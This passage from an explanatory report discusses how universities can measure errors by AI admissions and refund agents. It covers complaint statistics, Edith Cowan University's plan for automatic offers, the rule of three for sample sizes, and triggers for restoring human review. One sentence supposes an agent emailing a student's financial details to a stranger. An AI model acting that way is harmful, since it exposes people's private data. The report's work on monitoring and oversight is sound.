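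Student complaints have similar limits. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, received 4,234 complaints in 2025, and 20% of students got a favourable outcome, according to its *Trends in complaints*. The report identifies enrolment and withdrawal as points where processes can break down for international students. But students normally have to finish their university's procedure before going to the OIA, which quotes the adjudicator, Helen Megarry, as saying "we only see the tip of the iceberg". In late 2025, students took about three months to bring a complaint after finishing that procedure, and the OIA took an average of 81 days to process one. A university that waited for the OIA's decisions would learn of a faulty approval step about half a year after its own procedure had ended.

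Complaints also depend on who feels able to complain. Law students are the most overrepresented group at the OIA, perhaps because they are more confident with formal processes. In Australia, the National Student Ombudsman's *NSO Annual Report 2024-25* reports 1,470 complaints in the office's first five months, most often about course administration. Some of these will have resulted from better access to a complaints body rather than worse administration.

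The largest gap is in errors that students cannot see or, as with overpayments, have little reason to report. A student who receives $300 too little may not notice because she doesn't know the formula. If the agent emails her financial details to a stranger, she may never find out. Suppose 100 serious errors a year get past the withdrawal office's reviewers: 50 overpayments that nobody reports, 30 underpayments that are hard to check, and 20 obvious mistakes. If students query one in ten of the underpayments and half of the obvious mistakes, the office learns of 13 errors.

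The office would hear about more errors if each refund email included the withdrawal date and the calculation. Complaints would then probably rise even if the number of errors stayed the same, so the office shouldn't treat the rise as a failure or set its managers a target for reducing complaints. It should trace each upheld complaint to the log, check what the reviewer saw, and turn the case into a seeded test.

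### Edith Cowan University's plan for automatic offers

A university with good measurements may conclude that some actions no longer need a person's approval. Edith Cowan University in Western Australia has said publicly that it wants to move towards this. It receives about 70,000 admissions applications a year, according to iTnews, up from the "over 60,000" reported in *ECU adopts Tribal solution to manage admissions* (Bushell-Embling, 2023).

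The university's AI Advantage system uses technology from the software company Databricks. It combines published entry requirements, the application form, uploaded documents and the university's records, then recommends a decision and shows how the evidence relates to the course requirements. Staff can review the recommendation before finalising the outcome, and the system sends uncertain or complex applications to an experienced assessor.

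Peter Corbett, the director of student administration, said the university was now "reasonably confident we don't need a human-in-the-loop every time" and would like the system to make automatic offers. Annette Thompson, the associate director of admissions, stressed that speed matters because applicants expect quick decisions and slow universities lose them to competitors. She also said some decisions would still go to human assessors and the university did not intend to replace human judgement completely. The university hopes the system will eventually predict eligibility for courses and scholarships as well. It gave no timeline, and iTnews reports no error rate or sample size to support the university's confidence.

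### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a university checks n randomly chosen recommendations and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

If a check of 300 cases finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, so there could still be up to about 700 errors a year among 70,000 applications. If a check of 3,000 cases finds none, the bound is 0.1%, or about 70 errors a year. The true number could be zero in both cases, but neither sample would be large enough to show it. These figures are illustrative and are not findings about Edith Cowan University.

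A case is clean only if somebody checked it properly, so 3,000 logged approvals don't count as clean cases. If the checkers would notice only 80% of serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate from 300 clean cases rises from 1% to 1.25%, or 875 errors a year. The university has to know what share of serious errors its checkers catch before it can use the rule. In the safest check, one person decides each sampled application without seeing the recommendation, and a colleague settles any differences between the decision and the recommendation.

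The rule also applies separately to each group. If only 30 of the 3,000 applicants hold an unfamiliar foreign qualification, the bound for them is about 10%, however good the overall figure is. A university could start by automating offers to local school leavers, whose results come from a reliable database, and keep human approval for everyone else.

Even a good accuracy figure isn't enough to determine how much review a university can remove. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A likely reason is that the second system was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

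Requiring an agent to make no errors before removing human reviewers is too strict, since staff make mistakes too and a queue delays everyone. It is more reasonable to compare the errors reviewers stop with the wrongful rejections and delays they cause. If reviewers catch almost none of the errors deliberately planted in tests, removing them loses little protection. But this doesn't mean the system is safe, so the university may need better review instead.

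### Automatic offers and automatic refusals

An automatic offer gives the applicant what she asked for, but it can hurt her if she isn't qualified, because she may pay a deposit or move to another country before the university discovers the mistake. If the course has limited places, a wrong offer may also take one from someone else. The university will probably discover the mistake once she enrols and staff see how she does.

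A wrongly refused applicant usually goes elsewhere. The university never sees how she would have done, and she may not know that the software misread her transcript. Appeals and later results are therefore poor ways to detect wrongful refusals, and a record of sound offers shouldn't justify automatic refusals.

Automating only the offers could still weaken the review of everyone else. If the system makes the easy offers, every application that reaches an assessor is one it did not accept, and a busy assessor may start to treat that as a reason to refuse. The ICO has found something similar in recruitment, where managers weighed up the scores, profiles and responses of successful candidates but rejected others with a click because of a low automated score. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated decisions. An admissions office can guard against this by hiding the system's recommendation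 until the assessor has decided, and by adding randomly chosen strong applicants to the queue.

### When to restore review

Removing an approval step should be reversible. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before launch can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, and Gaube and colleagues warn that a model's performance can decline over time. A university should therefore keep checking random cases after it removes the step, and decide in advance what would lead it to restore the step.

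| Trigger | Why earlier checks may no longer apply | Review to restore |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or new instructions to the model | It may make different mistakes. | All automatic offers, until a new sample is clean |
| A change in policy or entry requirements | The system may still apply the old rule. | All offers for the affected courses |
| An unusual intake, such as applicants from a new country | The earlier sample contained few similar cases. | All offers to that group |
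| A change to the application form or a connected database | Information may be missing or in the wrong field. | All offers that use the changed data |
| Too many errors in the random checks | The error rate may have risen. | All offers of that kind |
| A jump in appeals or in the share of applicants receiving offers | Something may have changed without anyone noticing. | A large random sample within a day |

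The university needs to set a number for how many errors are too many. If it tolerates one serious error in 1,000 cases and checks 400 random cases a month, an error rate at that limit would produce two or more errors in the sample in only about 6% of months. Two errors in a month is therefore a sensible trigger for bringing the reviewers back, although it will occasionally do so when the error rate is acceptable.

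The UK regulator's audit guidance, the ICO's *Human review*, suggests returning to manual review when results fall outside the agreed tolerance, with an agreed period for developers to fix the problem. A university that has moved all its assessors to other jobs could not do this at short notice. Reviewing 70,000 applications at ten minutes each would take about 225 hours a week, averaged over a year, and more at the busiest time.
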